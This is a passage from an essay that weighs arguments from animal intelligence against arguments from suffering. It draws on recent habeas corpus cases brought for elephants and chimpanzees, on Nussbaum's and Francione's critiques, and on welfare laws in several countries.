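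This complaint applies better to an argument that makes autonomy a requirement for being considered at all than to one about harm. An elephant's memory and social needs affect what decades in an enclosure do to her, as Osvath argued about chimpanzees in cages. A court could examine what a cage does to a hen in the same way, without first asking whether hens are clever, though it might find less harm or a different kind of harm.

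In January 2025, Colorado's highest court decided a case about five elderly African elephants and reached the same result as New York's highest court. The vote was 6–0, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Elephants Aren’t People and Can’t Sue to Leave a Zoo*. Justice Berkenkotter (2025), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society*, held that Colorado's habeas corpus statute covers only a "person", and that an elephant isn't one, however sophisticated its mind, because nobody gets the statute's protection by passing "some type of autonomous capacity test". The trial court had taken the group's factual claims as true, including that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary, but dismissed the case because the zoo was breaking no law.

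At the hearing, the group conceded that it wasn't arguing against keeping very smart dogs as pets. This makes the case for elephants look less threatening, but it also makes the principle less clear. If autonomy gives an animal a right to liberty, a very smart dog might seem to have that right too. Perhaps living in a family home doesn't frustrate a dog the way living in a zoo frustrates an elephant, but that is again an argument about harm.

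Courts have continued to turn these cases down:

- In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal on behalf of a group of zoo chimpanzees, as Pluta (2026), in *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*, reports. Justice Elizabeth Welch would have heard it because of evidence that chimpanzees can "think, feel, love, grieve, and yearn", according to Coleman (2026), in *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*.
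- In October 2026 a Pennsylvania appeals court rejected a petition for five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo. Judge Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, called them chattels, meaning movable property, and adopted a trial judge's view that any change should come from the legislature.

Hawaii's Supreme Court heard a similar case, about two elephants named Mari and Vaigai, on 9 November 2026 and had not announced a decision by early December. The elephants live in a 1.5-acre enclosure at the Honolulu Zoo (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*). The group still relies on evidence about intelligence. Six days before the hearing, it published *Elephant Cognition Experts Make the Case for Mari and Vaigai’s Liberty* (Fern, 2026).

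In 2016, a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia, and she moved from a zoo to a sanctuary in Brazil. American courts have never granted a habeas petition for an animal, so we don't know how a victory there would affect other animals. Their rulings exclude chimpanzees and chickens on the same ground, so they don't treat less intelligent animals any worse.

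### Nussbaum's objection and Wise's reply

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum calls Wise's argument the "So Like Us" approach. She thinks it keeps the ancient idea of a ladder of nature with humans at the top, and only moves a few species up to our level. Like Davis, she objects to ranking animals by what humans happen to be good at. She thinks ranking them at all starts to look silly once we count all their abilities.

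Nussbaum's practical complaint is that Wise's theory helps only a few species. It offers nothing to pigs and chickens, although they suffer terribly, or to polar bears that are losing their habitat. In McCordick's *Martha Nussbaum’s Case for Animal Rights*, an interview about her 2023 book *Justice for Animals*, she adds that being like us is not a good reason to treat an animal well.

Nussbaum also thinks the approach draws attention to the wrong facts about the animals it does help. *Unlocking the Cage*, a 2016 documentary about Wise's lawsuits, spends a good deal of time on apes using sign language. Apes can learn to sign, but as far as she knows they don't sign to each other in the wild, so she calls signing a "pet trick". To learn what a chimpanzee loses in captivity, it would be more useful to watch how chimpanzees live with each other.

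Wise saw the claim for apes as the start of a longer campaign for other animals. Nussbaum reports that in the film he speaks of "kicking the first door open." He thought lawyers have to start where their audience is, and that people would panic if they had to consider every right for every animal at once. Nussbaum accepts that he knows his audience, but replies that even a claim for apes needs limits, since Wise had to assure judges that he wasn't asking them to let chimpanzees roam free. She thinks a modest claim for many species need not be any more frightening than one for apes, and that people will eventually notice if campaigners appeal to likeness to humans for apes but give some other reason for pigs.

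Nussbaum may be too quick to say that Wise's theory offers pigs and chickens nothing. A pig that uses a mirror to find food plausibly wants something and is trying to get it, and hens can wait for a delayed reward. If the required sense of self is as basic as Davidson's summary suggests, many farm animals might have practical autonomy. Judge Rivera's dissent in the Happy case based liberty on autonomy, and DiFiore made a similar point, that the word could apply to "a vast number of species". So farm animals are left out mainly because Wise wanted strong evidence and chose the clients most likely to impress a judge. That is a reasonable way to choose a first case, but a judge who is impressed by an elephant's resemblance to us doesn't yet have a reason to consider hens.

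Nussbaum's alternative is the capabilities approach, which focuses on what an animal is able to do and be. Each species would have its own list of important opportunities, and justice would require that every animal reach a minimum level of each. An elephant, for example, needs a herd and a lot of space. Intelligence therefore affects what an animal needs, but an animal doesn't have to be intelligent to count morally. Nussbaum supported Happy's release on this basis in *Amicus Brief*, so one can reject Wise's reasoning and still want his clients to win.

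Her approach is less clear about what to do when needs conflict. OpenGlobalRights' review of her book, *Justice for Animals*, points out that she recommends keeping city cats indoors, although roaming is among the opportunities that matter to them, and that she seems to permit some harmful medical experiments. The reviewer thinks her approach describes what is good for animals but doesn't give consistent principles for how to treat them. The theory might therefore include hens without making clear what they are entitled to.

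### Francione's game that animals can't win

Francione thinks that arguments from intelligence fail even the cleverest animals. In a 2012 Abolitionist Approach post, *Only Sentience Matters*, he calls such arguments the "similar minds" approach and compares it to a game that animals can never win. We have long known that great apes are very like us, and we still use them. He expects people to decide that animals are still not similar enough, however much scientists discover. He also says that lists of special animals tend, conveniently, to leave out chickens and dairy cows.

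The American court cases fit this prediction well. The judges heard evidence of abilities once thought uniquely human, and answered that no such evidence could ever be enough. But in 2015 the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would stop supporting biomedical research on chimpanzees, having earlier said that their likeness to humans demanded a stronger justification for using them. It helped that scientists no longer needed chimpanzees for most of this work, but "never" is still too strong. Chimpanzees gained protection from one kind of use, though they are still property and still live in zoos.

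Francione could answer that people gave up using chimpanzees only when they had little to lose by it. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but arguments from sentience face the same problem, because people are reluctant to give up animal products they like, such as eggs.

### Laws that rest on suffering

A law can give clever animals special protection without neglecting others. New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act of 1999 allows experiments on great apes only in the interests of the apes themselves or their species, and its general rules against ill-treatment also cover octopuses, crabs and lobsters.

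The European Union's 2010 directive on animal experiments is similar. It bans nearly all experiments on great apes, and its preamble refers to their closeness to humans and their advanced social skills. Its general rules for reducing pain also cover octopuses and their relatives, because of evidence that they can suffer. In both laws, the apes' extra protection adds to a minimum that many other animals share. But the extra protection hasn't spread far beyond apes. The directive still allows experiments on monkeys for some purposes, and on pigs and rats for many more.

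The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 applies to every vertebrate other than humans, without singling out apes, and also to octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Octopuses are famously clever, so crabs are better evidence that a law can cover animals that few people admire for their minds. Birch's report on both groups considered some kinds of learning, but as evidence that the animals feel pain.

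The Act covers many animals but requires fairly little. It set up a committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect animals' welfare, and ministers have to respond. It doesn't make boiling a crab alive a crime. New York's cruelty law covers even more animals, defining an animal as "every living creature except a human being". Yet DiFiore observed that people routinely keep pigs and chickens in far less space than Happy had. In her brief for Happy, Nussbaum likewise argues that the cruelty laws in all fifty American states do little to limit the suffering people cause.

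Laws based on suffering tend to cover more animals than the special rules for apes, but those rules give apes stronger protection. Intelligence is only one possible reason for the difference. Another is that a great many people earn a living from pigs and chickens, and very few from experiments on chimpanzees. Nussbaum told McCordick that the main American animal welfare statutes leave out the animals people eat because the industry blocks their inclusion. The industry would also oppose a law that protected pigs as firmly as apes, even if every legislator thought pigs were highly intelligent.

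### Whether protection has spread

Wise's own campaign spread from chimpanzees to elephants, but elephants are also intelligent. Hens have gained some protection from laws that respond to what cages do to them, without anyone having to show that hens resemble us. The European Union decided in 1999 to phase out bare battery cages, eleven years before its near-ban on ape experiments. Nussbaum points to California's requirement that eggs sold in the state be cage-free, which other states have begun to copy.

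Laws for hens and crabs advanced while lawyers were arguing about elephants, which counts against the fear that defending clever animals makes the others worse off than before. But these advances give little support to Wise's hope either. The European rules for hens can't have resulted from an ape law that came later, and the case for including crabs in the British Act rested on evidence about crabs.

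We can't tell from the record what would have happened if campaigners had spent the same money and attention on chickens. The law might protect hens better by now. Or perhaps some people who first heard about Happy went on to worry about hens, as Wise would have hoped. One could compare countries that protect apes with countries that don't, and see which later did more for farm animals. But few countries protect apes, and those that do probably cared more about animals to begin with.
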